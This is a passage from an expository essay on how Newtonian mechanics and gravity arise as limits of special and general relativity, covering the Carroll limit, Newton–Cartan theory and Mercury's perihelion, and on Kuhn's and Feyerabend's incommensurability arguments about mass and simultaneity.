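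A more serious difficulty is that c is a constant of nature, and in 1973 the philosopher Thomas Nickles asked what it could mean to vary it. In 1989 the physicist Fritz Rohrlich argued that the limit describes a series of imaginary worlds, each with faster light than the one before. Such a series can connect the mathematics of the two theories, but it cannot explain why Newton's formulas work in our world, where light has one speed. To explain that, Rohrlich wrote, one has to state which quantity is negligible compared with which other.

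Fletcher (2019), in *On the Reduction of General Relativity to Newtonian Gravitation*, answered the objection by separating the speed of light from the number that represents it, which depends on the units. Measured in airliner speeds, c is about 1.2 million. Measured in units of a snail's pace of 1 mm/s, it is about 300 billion. If physicists choose units to suit the process they are describing, the number for c grows as the process gets slower, although light travels no faster. Letting c go to infinity can then describe slower and slower processes in the same world, for which v²/c² becomes negligible.

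### Why low speed is not enough

Kinetic energy involves only one speed, but converting one observer's measurements into another's also involves distances and times, so a low speed alone does not guarantee Newton's result.

Suppose that two observers pass each other at a steady speed v and set their clocks to zero as they meet. The first observer records an event at distance x, along the line of motion, and at time t. According to special relativity, the second observer assigns the event the distance and time

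x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx/c²).

Physicists call this the *Lorentz transformation*. In Newton's mechanics they use the *Galilean transformation* instead:

x′ = x − vt, t′ = t.

At low speed γ is almost exactly 1, so the two rules for distance agree, but the rules for time still differ by the term vx/c². For a person walking at 1 m/s, that term is about 11 billionths of a billionth of a second for each metre of distance. This is negligible across a room, but the term grows in proportion to x, and assuming low speed does not limit x.

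The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, or 2.4 × 10²² m. Suppose one person stands still while another walks past at 1 m/s towards Andromeda. At the moment they pass, vx/c² is about 260,000 seconds, or three days. An event in Andromeda that is happening "now" for the walker will happen three days later for the person standing still. For somebody walking the other way, "now" in Andromeda falls three days earlier. Neither walker can notice the difference, because light from any of these events takes 2.5 million years to arrive. The definitions of "now" differ by days even though γ at walking speed differs from 1 by less than one part in 10¹⁷.

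Getting the Galilean rule requires assuming that vx/c² is small compared with t. *On the electrodynamics of moving bodies at low velocities* (de Montigny and Rousseaux) states the usual condition as two requirements, that speeds be low and that time intervals be long compared with the time light takes to cross the distances involved. The same walker and galaxy meet both requirements if the event lies a billion years in the future, since a shift of three days is then negligible. People seldom notice the second requirement because everyday life easily satisfies it, as light crosses a city in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

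### Group contraction

The Lorentz transformations form a group, in the sense described earlier in the discussion of Saunders, and one can take the limit of the whole group at once. Erdal Inönü and Eugene Wigner set out a general method for this in 1953 and called it *contraction*.

The globe and the flat map are again a simpler case. If a transparent cap fitted over a globe slides a distance d north, then d east, d south and d west, each time by turning about the globe's centre, it ends up twisted by about (d/R)² radians, where R is the globe's radius. A sheet moved this way on a flat table would return exactly to its starting position. The twist is about 1.4 degrees for slides of 1,000 km and far too small to see for slides of 1 km. As d/R approaches zero, the twist disappears and the rule for combining slides on a globe becomes the rule for a flat table.

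Changes of velocity behave in much the same way. Suppose an observer speeds up by v in one direction, then by v in a direction at right angles, and then undoes the first change, followed by the second. In Newton's mechanics the observer ends up as before. In special relativity the observer's axes end up turned by about v²/c² radians, which is a little over half a degree at a tenth of the speed of light. As v²/c² approaches zero, the turn disappears, and changes of velocity can be made in any order with the same result. The group still has ten independent kinds of transformation (three rotations, three changes of velocity, and shifts along the three directions of space and in time), and only the rules for combining them have changed.

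The group has the same structure for every finite value of c. A group with c equal to a million is the same as one with c equal to a billion, written in different units. The Galilean group, which is the limit, is different because it has no special speed, and a physicist who had only that group could not work out the value of c from it. Similarly, a surveyor who knows only flat geometry cannot work out the Earth's radius.

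Contraction also yields special relativity from de Sitter relativity, in the limit of regions so small that the curvature of the universe does not matter. *Kinematical versus Dynamical Contractions* (2014) discusses a family of eleven groups that could relate observers to one another. The family includes the groups of Newton's mechanics and special relativity, and the de Sitter groups, which suit an expanding or oscillating universe.

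### Other limits of the same equations

In the Andromeda example, the term that the Galilean rule omits matters and a term that it keeps does not. Over three days the walker covers about 260 km, which is nothing compared with the distance to Andromeda, so the correction vt to the event's position is negligible. The correction to its time is the whole effect. The rules that describe this case are therefore

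x′ = x, t′ = t − vx/c².

Lévy-Leblond (1965), in *Une nouvelle limite non-relativiste du groupe de Poincaré*, derived this second limit of the relativistic rules. He named it after Lewis Carroll, whose Alice runs hard and stays in the same place in *Through the Looking-Glass*. In the Carroll limit, all observers agree on where an event happens but disagree about when, the reverse of the Galilean case. Duval, Gibbons and colleagues (2014), in *Carroll versus Newton and Galilei*, describe the two as dual concepts of time. Formally, letting c go to zero gives the Carroll group, so nothing can travel from one place to another. De Montigny and Rousseaux regard the resulting loss of causal connection as the limit's main drawback.

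A limit of a successful theory need not be a theory that anybody once held. Nobody had believed in a Carroll world, the limit of relativity where c goes to zero, before Lévy-Leblond derived it. Such a limit can still be useful, and the Collège de France (2026) reading list for Marc Henneaux's lectures on gravity includes one lesson on the Carroll case.

Electromagnetism shows the same dependence on what one assumes, and here both results have practical uses. When an observer moves at velocity **v** through an electric field **E** and a magnetic field **B**, the fields that the observer measures are mixtures of the two. If one merely assumes that v is small, the relativistic rules become

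**E**′ = **E** + **v** × **B**, **B**′ = **B** − **v** × **E**/c²,

where × is the vector product, which gives a vector at right angles to both of the others. These rules look reasonable, and de Montigny and Rousseaux say that many textbooks contain them. But they are inconsistent with Newton's mechanics. Apply them once for velocity **v** and again for a further velocity **w**, and the electric field becomes

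**E**″ = **E** + (**v** + **w**) × **B** − **w** × (**v** × **E**)/c².

In Newtonian mechanics, changing velocity by **v** and then by **w** should give the same result as a single change by **v** + **w**. The last term prevents this, so the approximate rules do not form a group.

Le Bellac and Lévy-Leblond found in 1973 that there are two consistent ways to remove the unwanted term. Which one applies depends on how E compares with cB, the magnetic field strength multiplied by c, which has the same units as E. In the *magnetic limit*, E is much smaller than cB, the first rule stays the same and the second becomes **B**′ = **B**. In the *electric limit*, E is much larger than cB, the second rule stays the same and the first becomes **E**′ = **E**. A strong electromagnet of one tesla is well within the magnetic limit, because its cB is 300 million volts per metre, about a hundred times the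 electric field at which air sparks.

Each limit also removes a different term from Maxwell's equations. Manfredi (2013) explains in *Non-relativistic limits of Maxwell's equations* that the magnetic limit drops the displacement current, the term by which a changing electric field produces a magnetic one. The electric limit drops the term by which a changing magnetic field produces an electric one. Neither limit contains light waves, because the electric and magnetic fields in a light wave continually regenerate each other, which requires both terms. Engineers call the two limits magnetoquasistatics and electroquasistatics, and de Montigny and Rousseaux point out that much current technology that does not involve waves relies on them.

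Le Bellac and Lévy-Leblond remarked that a mid-nineteenth-century physicist could have devised such laws. A physicist must fix a ratio of field strengths as well as a ratio of speeds to derive either set from relativity, so low speed alone does not determine a single theory of electricity and magnetism.

### Newton's acceleration from a weak field

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has no gravitational force. Mass affects how clocks run and how distances add up, and a falling body follows the path between two events on which its own clock records more time than on any neighbouring path. Newton's acceleration follows from this rule in a few steps.

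Let φ be Newton's gravitational potential, which at distance r from a mass M is −GM/r, where G is the gravitational constant. If the field is weak and changes slowly, general relativity relates the time τ on a body's own clock to the time t on a distant clock by

(dτ/dt)² ≈ (1 + 2φ/c²) − (1 − 2φ/c²) v²/c².

The first bracket describes the slowing of clocks near a mass, and the second describes the curvature of space. For a slow body, the curvature of space enters only through φv²/c⁴, a product of two tiny ratios. Dropping that and taking the square root leaves

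dτ/dt ≈ 1 + φ/c² − v²/2c².

The total time on the body's clock is therefore the time on the distant clock minus 1/c² times the sum, along the path, of (½v² − φ). The path with the most clock time is the path on which this sum is smallest. In ordinary mechanics the same requirement is the principle of least action. To see what it implies, shift the path slightly, by a small displacement **δ** that is zero at both ends. The sum changes by the total of −(**a** + ∇φ)·**δ**, where **a** is the body's acceleration and ∇φ the rate at which φ changes from place to place. This total can vanish for every possible shift only if

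**a** = −∇φ.

Near a mass M, this gives an acceleration of GM/r² towards the mass, which is Newton's law. The mass of the falling body does not appear in the calculation, so all bodies fall alike. In Newton's mechanics, they fall alike only because the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, an equality the theory does not explain.

The calculation assumed the form of φ, which comes from the other half of the theory, Einstein's field equation. This equation relates the geometry of space and time to the matter present. For weak fields and slow matter with little pressure, it reduces to Poisson's equation, ∇²φ = 4πGρ, where ρ is the density of mass. Newton's theory contains the same equation, and its solution outside a spherical body is the potential −GM/r. Einstein chose the constant in his field equation so that the two would match, so the theory derives how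 gravity depends on distance in this limit but takes its strength as an input.

The ratio GM/rc² has to be small. At the surface of the Earth it is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and at the surface of the Sun about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A clock on the ground therefore loses about 0.02 seconds a year compared with a clock far from the Earth, and a clock at the surface of the Sun would lose about a minute a year.

Two clocks, one a metre above the other, run at rates that differ by about one part in 10¹⁶. Newton's acceleration is this difference multiplied by c², which is 9 × 10¹⁶ in metres and seconds, giving 9.8 m/s². That is why such a small effect can hold people to the ground. The curvature of space is about as large as the effect on clocks, but it is multiplied by v², the square of the object's speed, rather than c², so it hardly affects a falling apple. Einstein had expected space to remain flat at this level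 of approximation. When he found in November 1915 that it did not, he told his friend Michele Besso of his astonishment.

The approximation becomes poor where GM/rc² is not small. Hovering at a distance r from a mass, without falling or orbiting, requires an acceleration equal to Newton's GM/r² divided by √(1 − 2GM/rc²). On Earth the correction is less than one part in a billion. On a neutron star, the dense remnant of a collapsed star, with 1.4 times the Sun's mass and a radius of 12 km, Newton's formula gives a value that is too small by nearly a fifth.

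### The 43 arcseconds of Mercury

When a theory survives as an approximation, the terms physicists dropped to reach it predict where it will fail. The best-known case is Mercury's orbit, an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly round the Sun. In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets should move the perihelion by about 532 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but the observed figure is about 575. Urbain Le Verrier reported a discrepancy in 1859, and astronomers then searched without success for an unknown planet closer to the Sun.

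If one keeps the next terms in the weak-field calculation, including the curvature of space, the perihelion advances in each orbit by an extra angle of

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²) radians,

where M is the Sun's mass, a is the orbit's average radius (57.9 million km) and e measures how elongated the ellipse is (0.206). This gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or about a tenth of an arcsecond. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, and the extra advance adds up to 43 arcseconds.

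Einstein did not adjust the formula to fit Mercury. G, the Sun's mass and the speed of light were already known, and he had set the remaining constant by matching Newton's law. The same calculation gives Newton's result if stopped early and the correction if carried further. This is the strongest kind of containment, because the newer theory explains both the old one's success and the size of its error.

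Mercury's orbit also shows that Newtonian predictions can become inaccurate even when GM/rc² is small. The ratio is only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at Mercury's distance from the Sun, but the error in the perihelion's predicted position grows by 43 arcseconds a century. After about one and a half million years, the error would reach half a turn, and Newton's theory would place the perihelion on the wrong side of the Sun.

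### Newton–Cartan theory

The weak-field derivation applies only to particular situations, such as slow bodies far from an isolated mass, and depends on a suitable choice of coordinates. *An Observer's View on Relativity* (2018) criticises the standard derivations for relying on coordinates rather than geometrical structures. Fletcher objects that a collection of formulas from such derivations covers only a small fragment of relativity. A more general approach would take the limit of whole spacetimes, meaning all their events together with their geometry and matter.

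Special relativity, which has no gravity, shows how such a limit works. For two events separated by time t and distances x, y and z, the time τ on a clock that travels steadily from one to the other satisfies

τ² = t² − (x² + y² + z²)/c².

As 1/c² approaches zero, proper time τ becomes coordinate time t, so all clocks measure the same time between two events, however they have moved. This is Newton's absolute time. The corresponding formula for distance, x² + y² + z² − c²t², has a finite limit only for events that happen at the same time. The single geometry of space and time therefore separates into one rule for measuring time and another for measuring distance.

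Physicists often picture this with light cones. An event's light cone consists of all the events that light leaving it could reach and all the events that light arriving at it could have come from. As the speed of light increases relative to everything else, the cones open wider and, in the limit, flatten into sheets, each containing all the events that happen at one moment.

The physicist Jürgen Ehlers extended this picture to gravity in a 1981 paper, republished in English in 2019. His *frame theory* is a single set of equations with an adjustable number λ, which stands for 1/c². *Existence of families of spacetimes with a Newtonian limit* (Oliynyk and Schmidt, 2009) explains that the equations are equivalent to general relativity when λ is greater than zero and reduce to Newtonian gravity when λ equals zero. In this framework, a relativistic situation has a Newtonian limit if a corresponding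 family of solutions converges as λ approaches zero.

Malament (1986), in *Gravity and Spatial Geometry*, considered families of solutions of Einstein's equation in which the light cones flatten into sheets and the density, momentum and stress of matter remain finite. He showed that the limit of any such family obeys a version of Poisson's equation in which the density of matter determines the curvature of spacetime. This is *Newton–Cartan theory*, which the mathematicians Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs developed in the 1920s. It keeps Newton's absolute time but replaces his gravitational force with curvature, so a falling body moves as straight as it can through curved spacetime.

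Two falling apples illustrate this curvature. If they are dropped from a height of 100 m, one metre apart, they land about 0.016 mm closer together because both fall towards the centre of the Earth. In Newton's theory, the force on each apple points in a slightly different direction. In Newton–Cartan theory, no force acts on either apple, and the curvature makes their paths converge, just as the Earth's curvature makes the paths of two people converge when they walk due north from different points on the equator. Both theories predict the same 0.016 mm.

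Malament also found that space must be flat in the limit, even though spacetime need not be. The limiting form of Einstein's equation makes the Ricci curvature of space zero at any given moment, and a three-dimensional space with no Ricci curvature has no curvature at all. Relativity thus gives a reason for the Euclidean geometry that Newton assumed. The curvature of space that surprised Einstein is a correction that shrinks to zero in the limit.

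Recovering Newton's gravitational force takes a further step. Any solution of Newton's theory with a force can be rewritten as a Newton–Cartan spacetime in which bodies follow the same paths. A theorem named after the physicist Andrzej Trautman gives the reverse translation, from a Newton–Cartan spacetime to flat spacetime with a gravitational force, provided the curvature satisfies an additional condition. Malament's limits satisfy this condition automatically. For the force to come from a potential, as Newton's does, the spacetime must also have no overall rotation, in a sense the theorem defines.

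Even then the force is not unique. If every body in the universe had the same extra acceleration in the same direction, no measurement of their relative motions would reveal it, as Newton recognised in a corollary to his laws of motion. The same relative motions can therefore be described with or without an added uniform gravitational force. Physicists usually remove this ambiguity by assuming that all the mass lies in one region and that the force falls to zero far from it. This assumption is reasonable for the solar system, but it has no clear meaning in a universe filled evenly with matter, where nowhere is far from all the mass.

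General relativity reproduces the predictions of Newton's theory of gravity under fairly mild conditions. It also contains Poisson's law, though initially as a law about curvature. It yields the concept of a gravitational force only with an extra assumption about distant matter. Whether the recovery is complete arguably depends on whether one regards force as essential to Newton's theory or regards Newton–Cartan theory as the same theory in another notation.

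The disagreement also arises between relativistic theories. *The Classical Limit of Teleparallel Gravity* (2024) discusses a rival to general relativity that describes gravity using forces in a spacetime that is twisted but not curved. The two theories make the same predictions, so experiments cannot determine whether the relativistic theory that contains Newton's uses curvature or forces.

### Which quantities have to agree

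Taking the limit of whole spacetimes still involves choices, as it did in electromagnetism. The *Review on non-relativistic gravity* (2023) reports that expanding general relativity for a large speed of light can lead to two kinds of theory, depending on the matter present. One has absolute time. In the other, gravity still makes clocks run at different rates in different places, so the theory covers some strong gravitational fields and goes beyond Newton's.

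*Would Two Dimensions be World Enough for Spacetime?* (2017) shows that Newtonian gravity is not a limit of general relativity in a spacetime with one dimension of space and one of time. Newton's theory still makes sense there, but the geometrical side of Einstein's equation is zero for every geometry, so the equation does not allow any matter. Recovering Newtonian gravity in our own universe therefore depends on the number of dimensions as well as on low speeds and weak fields.

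Fletcher's central argument is that "the spacetimes approach a Newtonian one" has no definite meaning until we specify which quantities must approach their Newtonian values. Mathematically, this means choosing a topology (a rule for when two spacetimes count as close), and general relativity does not determine that choice.

Ehlers and Malament in effect required agreement at each point of spacetime taken separately. This does not guarantee agreement on total elapsed time, as an artificial example shows. Suppose there is a series of clocks numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Clock number n runs at the normal rate except in the first 1/n of a second, when it runs fast enough to gain one extra second. At any given moment after the start, all the clocks from some number onwards have finished their fast period, so the rate at that moment approaches the normal rate as n increases. Yet every clock ends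 up one second ahead, so the total time does not approach the normal total.

Physicists measure elapsed times, so Fletcher proposed a stricter requirement, that quantities converge uniformly over any bounded region of spacetime. Elapsed times along finite stretches of a path then converge as well. The ordinary examples, such as the empty spacetime of special relativity, meet this requirement.

No family of relativistic spacetimes would have a Newtonian limit if the approximation had to hold uniformly across an infinite spacetime, under a natural definition of closeness. The two kinds of geometry always differ somewhat, and the difference can become significant over an infinite region. Mercury's perihelion is a mild version of the same problem. Newton's theory gives its position accurately over any fixed period if GM/rc² is small enough, but for any fixed value of GM/rc² above zero, the prediction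 eventually becomes inaccurate.

Fletcher's requirement also leaves open whether every Newtonian spacetime is the limit of some relativistic family. Mathematicians have shown that many relativistic families approach Newtonian spacetimes, but that does not settle the question. Fletcher conjectured in 2019 that every Newtonian spacetime is such a limit, but had no proof. If the conjecture is false, Newton's theory allows some situations that general relativity does not contain even approximately.

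## Whether the recovered theory keeps its old meaning

Fletcher's conjecture concerns which Newtonian situations relativity can approximate. Even a complete match would leave open whether the symbols in the recovered equations mean what Newton meant by them. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that they do not. They called such pairs of theories *incommensurable*, meaning that no common language exists into which both can be translated without loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the word to Euclid's geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both.

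### Kuhn's argument

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, was answering the defenders of Newton mentioned earlier, who denied that relativity had contradicted him. Newton's mechanics is a special case of Einstein's, they said, and no theory can conflict with its own special case. Besides his reply about phlogiston, Kuhn objected that nobody had really derived Newton's mechanics from relativity. His argument has three premises:

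1. By adding to the laws of relativity the condition that (v/c)² is very small, one can derive statements with the same form as Newton's laws.
2. The symbols for position, time and mass in the derived statements still refer to relativistic position, time and mass, because restricting the speed does not change what a symbol stands for.
3. Relativistic position, time and mass are different quantities from Newton's. Newtonian mass is conserved, for example, while relativistic mass can turn into energy.

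The derived statements are therefore not Newton's laws. One can turn them into Newton's laws by redefining the symbols, but Kuhn observed that this step is not part of any derivation in the usual sense. It also requires hindsight, since nobody could have reinterpreted Newton's laws this way before Einstein.

Kuhn accepted that the derivation explains why Newton's laws seemed to work and justifies a driver in acting as though the universe were Newtonian. He compared this to teaching surveyors Earth-centred astronomy. The flat map is a similar case, because "down" keeps its spherical meaning in a statement derived from spherical geometry.

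The premise about symbols is hard to dispute, because a deduction is invalid if a word changes its meaning partway through. A low speed also does not make the two kinds of mass more alike in the respect Kuhn mentioned, since a kilogram of sugar on a shelf has a rest energy of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The argument therefore depends on whether the relativistic quantities differ from Newton's, and Kuhn supported that premise with only two sentences about mass.

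### Feyerabend's version

In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, Feyerabend attacked an account of explanation he found in the work of Ernest Nagel, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. On this account, scientists explain an older theory by deducing its laws from a newer one, and the deduction leaves the meanings of the old terms unchanged. He thought this was roughly right for generalisations such as "all ravens are black" but wrong for comprehensive theories.

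One of his examples was the medieval theory that a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower has put a moving force, called impetus, into it. A law of this theory agrees numerically with Newton's law of inertia. But the concept of impetus depends on a further law, that a constant force produces a constant velocity. In Newton's mechanics a constant force produces a constant acceleration, so impetus does not exist in a Newtonian world. One can therefore deduce the impetus law's numerical predictions from Newton's laws, but not a statement about impetus.

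Feyerabend made a similar argument about mass. In Newton's mechanics, mass is a property of the body itself, while in relativity it is a relation between the body and a coordinate system. The measured values agree for slow bodies, but he held that experimenters are measuring different things. Similarly, London time and Coordinated Universal Time are different standards, although clocks set to them agree in winter and differ by an hour in summer. He added that any definition of classical mass in relativistic terms would imply that light travels infinitely fast, which is false.

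Nagel had already considered a similar objection about temperature. In classical thermodynamics, physicists define the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Later physicists linked temperature to the average energy of molecules. Nagel agreed that redefining the word as molecular energy would change its meaning, and concluded that physicists need an additional hypothesis to connect the two meanings. Feyerabend replied that the hypothesis would be false, because the classical definition implies that heat never flows from cold to hot by itself, whereas molecular theory allows small fluctuations in that direction. He thought scientists who adopt a better theory should simply replace the old meanings.

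Feyerabend's conclusion was stronger than Kuhn's. He held that the predictions of two incommensurable theories can neither agree with nor contradict each other, because the same words express different claims in each. His account of observation still leaves a way to test one theory against the other. He argued that a sentence counts as an observation report because trained observers produce it in response to a situation, whatever they take it to be about. Two astronomers can therefore record the same motion of Mercury's perihelion while disagreeing about the nature of space and time. The recorded figure matches Einstein's prediction and not Newton's, so the astronomers can choose between the theories without first agreeing on what the words mean.

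### Deriving a theory and turning into it

In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Nickles pointed out that physicists and philosophers use the word "reduce" in opposite directions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers say the old theory reduces to the new one when one can derive the old theory's laws from the new theory. Physicists say the new theory reduces to the old one when its formulas turn into the old formulas in some limit. Nickles illustrated the physicists' sense with the relativistic formula for momentum, γmv, which becomes mv as the speed approaches zero.

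The argument of Kuhn and Feyerabend applies to the philosopher's sense, because a derivation of Newton's laws has to end with Newton's laws, and that depends on what their terms mean. A limit relates one formula to another, and the difference between γmv and mv at a tenth of the speed of light is half a per cent whatever Newton meant by "mass". The argument therefore doesn't undermine an engineer's use of Newton's formulas or a physicist's calculation of their errors. But physicists who call the result of the limit "Newton's mechanics" are also making a claim about meaning.

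The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner's account of reduction allows for the difference. On his account, scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory that strongly resembles the original but is more accurate. They then use the new theory to explain why the original worked as well as it did. For Newton's mechanics, the corrected version is Newton's formulas together with the small terms in v²/c². Fritz Rohrlich went further and argued that rigorously deriving the old mathematics by taking limits also counts as a reduction in the philosopher's sense. Kuhn could accept nearly all of Schaffner's account, since he also thought that relativity explains the success of Newton's laws. Rohrlich's proposal doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Kuhn's complaint was that the derived mathematics refers to different things.

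### The two relativistic masses

Physicists have used the word "mass" for two quantities in relativity, and the distinction helps in judging whether Newton's mass and Einstein's are different. A body's *rest mass*, m, does not depend on its speed. Its *relativistic mass*, γm, increases with speed and is 25 per cent greater than the rest mass at 0.6 times the speed of light.

Suppose two lumps of clay, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, move towards each other, each at that speed, and stick together. Before the collision, each lump has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg, which makes 2.5 kg in total. The combined lump is at rest, so its rest mass and relativistic mass are both 2.5 kg. The total relativistic mass has stayed the same, but the total rest mass has risen from 2 kg to 2.5 kg because the energy of motion has become heat inside the clay.

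At everyday speeds, nobody would notice. If two 1,000 kg cars collide head-on at 30 m/s, the heat adds about ten billionths of a gram. Newton's physicists never had to choose between the two quantities, and one word was enough for both. Each quantity makes some of their statements exactly true and others false:

| Newtonian statement | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
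|---|---|---|
| A body has the same mass for every observer | True | False |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| The masses of colliding bodies add up to the same total before and after | False | True |
| Force is mass times acceleration | False | True only for a push at right angles to the motion |

Kuhn and Feyerabend relied on different definitions of mass. Kuhn's remark that mass is convertible with energy is true of rest mass but not of relativistic mass, whose total stayed the same when the clay collided. Feyerabend's claim that mass depends on the observer is true only of relativistic mass.

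The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is no fact about which of the two Newton meant. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that the Newtonian word "mass" partially refers to both. A Newtonian sentence is then definitely true if it is true on both readings and definitely false if it is false on both. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is definitely true. None of the statements in the table is definitely true, although each is very nearly true for slow bodies. On this view the old word was ambiguous in a way nobody could have noticed at the time, which is a much milder failure than referring to nothing, as "impetus" does.

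John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977). Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, quotes their view that there is strong evidence that Newton's "mass" referred to rest mass. One reason to agree is that the result for momentum depends on how one reads "velocity". In relativity, momentum equals rest mass multiplied by the distance a body covers per second *on its own clock*. A lump of clay moving at 0.6 times the speed of light covers 0.75 light-seconds, or 1.25 times 0.6, for each second on a clock it carries. Newton assumed that all clocks agree, so he had no reason to say which clock he meant. Rest mass therefore makes two of the four statements true if one reads "velocity" as flexibly as Field read "mass".

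On this reading Newton was still wrong about collisions, but someone can be wrong about a quantity and still be talking about it, just as ancient astronomers who thought the Sun went round the Earth were still talking about the Sun. Kuhn inferred from Newton's and Einstein's different beliefs about mass that they meant different things by the word. That inference works if a theory's laws fix the meanings of its words, which is roughly what Feyerabend believed. But if a word can keep referring to the same thing while people learn more about it, Einstein may have corrected Newton's beliefs about the same mass.

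Rivadulla takes this second view and supports it with physics. A body's energy E and momentum p both depend on the observer, but the combination

E²/c² − p² = m²c²

does not. For one of the lumps of clay, E is 1.25mc² and p is 0.75mc, which gives 1.5625 − 0.5625 = 1 times m²c². An observer moving with the lump finds E = mc² and p = 0, and so the same answer. He also quotes a 1948 letter in which Einstein advised against speaking of the mass of a moving body and preferred to use only rest mass. Many physicists now agree, and Rivadulla calls the invariance of mass "devastating" to Kuhn and Feyerabend.

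It is a good answer to Feyerabend, who said that relativistic mass is a relation to a coordinate system. It does not answer Kuhn's point about conservation, because a quantity can have the same value for every observer and still change in a collision, as the clay shows. Invariance also does not prove that two quantities are identical, since electric charge is invariant too. Rivadulla adds that Newton's and Einstein's masses have the same units, but energy and torque (the turning effect of a force) also share units and are different quantities.

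Delhôtel (2018), in *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability*, concludes that arguments about mass cannot settle the dispute. He agrees with Rivadulla that relativistic mass is an unnecessary notion, but denies that the existence of an invariant rest mass justifies identifying it with Newton's mass. He turns to the rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's. As we saw in discussing Saunders, one can derive these rules for both theories together.

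Assume that space is alike everywhere and in every direction, and that whatever moves steadily for one observer moves steadily for all. The rules for two observers with relative speed v must then have the form

x′ = g(x − vt), t′ = gt + hx,

where g and h depend only on v. Now require that converting from one observer to another, and from there to a third, gives a rule of the same form. The algebra works only if h/(gv) has the same value for every speed. If this constant, λ, is zero, the result is the Galilean transformation. If it is negative, the result is the Lorentz transformation, with a special speed of 1/√(−λ). (Physicists discard positive values, which would allow two forward motions to combine into a backward one.)

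Delhôtel claims that Newton's mechanics and relativity are not logically disconnected. He does not claim that the derivation makes Newton's mechanics a limiting case of relativity, and he says that followers of Kuhn and Feyerabend can still hold their views about mass. The connection would be hard to deny for distance and time, since physicists can state the shared assumptions, and measure λ, before deciding which theory is right. In those assumptions, "time" means only what an observer's clocks read. However, the derivation does not show that everything Newton believed about time can be put in such neutral terms, and the difficulty arises with simultaneity.

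### Simultaneity

In Newton's mechanics, all observers agree on whether two events happen at the same time. No relation in relativity has all the properties of Newtonian simultaneity, and the two closest substitutes each lack an essential one.

One substitute is "simultaneous for observers at rest relative to the Earth". This keeps the Newtonian rule that if A happens at the same time as B, and B at the same time as C, then A happens at the same time as C. But observers moving relative to the Earth have their own, equally valid versions. As in the example of the walkers, people passing in the street can disagree by days about what is happening "now" in the Andromeda galaxy.

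The other is "too far apart for either event to influence the other, even at the speed of light". All observers agree on this relation, but it breaks the Newtonian rule. Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away, so everything that happens there within 2.5 million years before or after a handclap on Earth has this relation to the handclap. Two events a century apart at the same place in Andromeda could therefore both be "simultaneous" with the handclap, but not with each other.

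Both substitutes become Newton's relation in the limit where the light cones flatten into sheets, just as both relativistic masses become one mass. The difference is small over short distances, since the five-million-year gap in Andromeda shrinks to about seven millionths of a second for events a kilometre away. But rest mass is a single quantity, the same for everyone, that Newtonian physicists could plausibly have been measuring all along, and there is no equally good candidate for what they meant by "simultaneous". Most of what they said about particular events still makes sense if we assume they meant "simultaneous for us", but this interpretation does not work for their general belief that everyone shares the same present.

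Kuhn's argument is therefore stronger for time than for mass, his own example. Relativity very accurately approximates the clock readings that Newtonian physics predicts in a laboratory, but it contains no approximation to a present shared by everyone in the universe.

### Translating, learning and comparing

Some accounts of incommensurability go further than this evidence allows. Kuhn repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories are incomparable, but Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, describes him and Feyerabend as holding that the two concepts of mass are "too radically different to be compared at all". *Meta-Incommensurability* also distinguishes incommensurable from incomparable, using the word's mathematical origin. The side and diagonal of a square have no common unit of length, but we can still see that the diagonal is longer.

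Kuhn later narrowed the idea to small groups of related terms that cannot be translated from one theory to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that words for kinds of thing form a system in which no two kinds overlap unless one includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". In Ptolemy's astronomy the Sun is a planet and the Earth is not, while Copernicus reversed this. An astronomer who kept Ptolemy's vocabulary could not coherently say "the planets go round the Sun", because the Sun would be one of the planets.

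Kuhn thought that students learn "force" and "mass" at the same time, as part of such a system, by working through examples of Newton's laws of motion together with the law of the stretched spring or the law of gravity. A physicist cannot add the relativistic "mass" to this vocabulary, since the same bodies would then have to obey two sets of laws.

Kuhn had met the problem as a graduate student in the 1940s, when passages of Aristotle's physics seemed absurd to him. They began to make sense once he realised that the word translated as "motion" covered growth and other kinds of change as well as movement from place to place. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he wrote that historians reading old scientific texts typically find passages that make no sense, and that the standard response had been to ignore them or treat them as mistakes.

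One objection to Kuhn is that he explained Aristotle's word in modern English, which looks like translation. He answered that a historian who does this has learned a second language and must keep it separate from the first. Whether this counts as translation seems less important than the fact that people can do it. The table above explains Newton's "mass" to a reader who knows relativity, even though no single relativistic term replaces it in every sentence. Word-for-word substitution fails, but physics students, who usually learn Newton's mechanics before relativity, learn to use both vocabularies.

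Kuhn also thought that people can judge which theory is better. In a postscript to his book, he said that an outsider could usually tell later theories from earlier ones because the later ones predict more accurately and solve more problems. He called himself "a convinced believer in scientific progress". He denied only that successive theories give an ever closer account of what exists, and remarked that in some important respects Einstein's general relativity is closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's.

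That remark fits gravity, which Newton treated as a force and Einstein did not. It is less convincing for mass and time. Physicists who accept relativity can work out why Newton needed only one word for two quantities in each case, and at what speeds and distances he would have needed a second word.

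## Limits that do not work smoothly in quantum and statistical physics

As a body slows down, the relativistic corrections to Newton's formulas shrink steadily to nothing. Many other limits in physics are less well behaved, as a school equation can illustrate. Take
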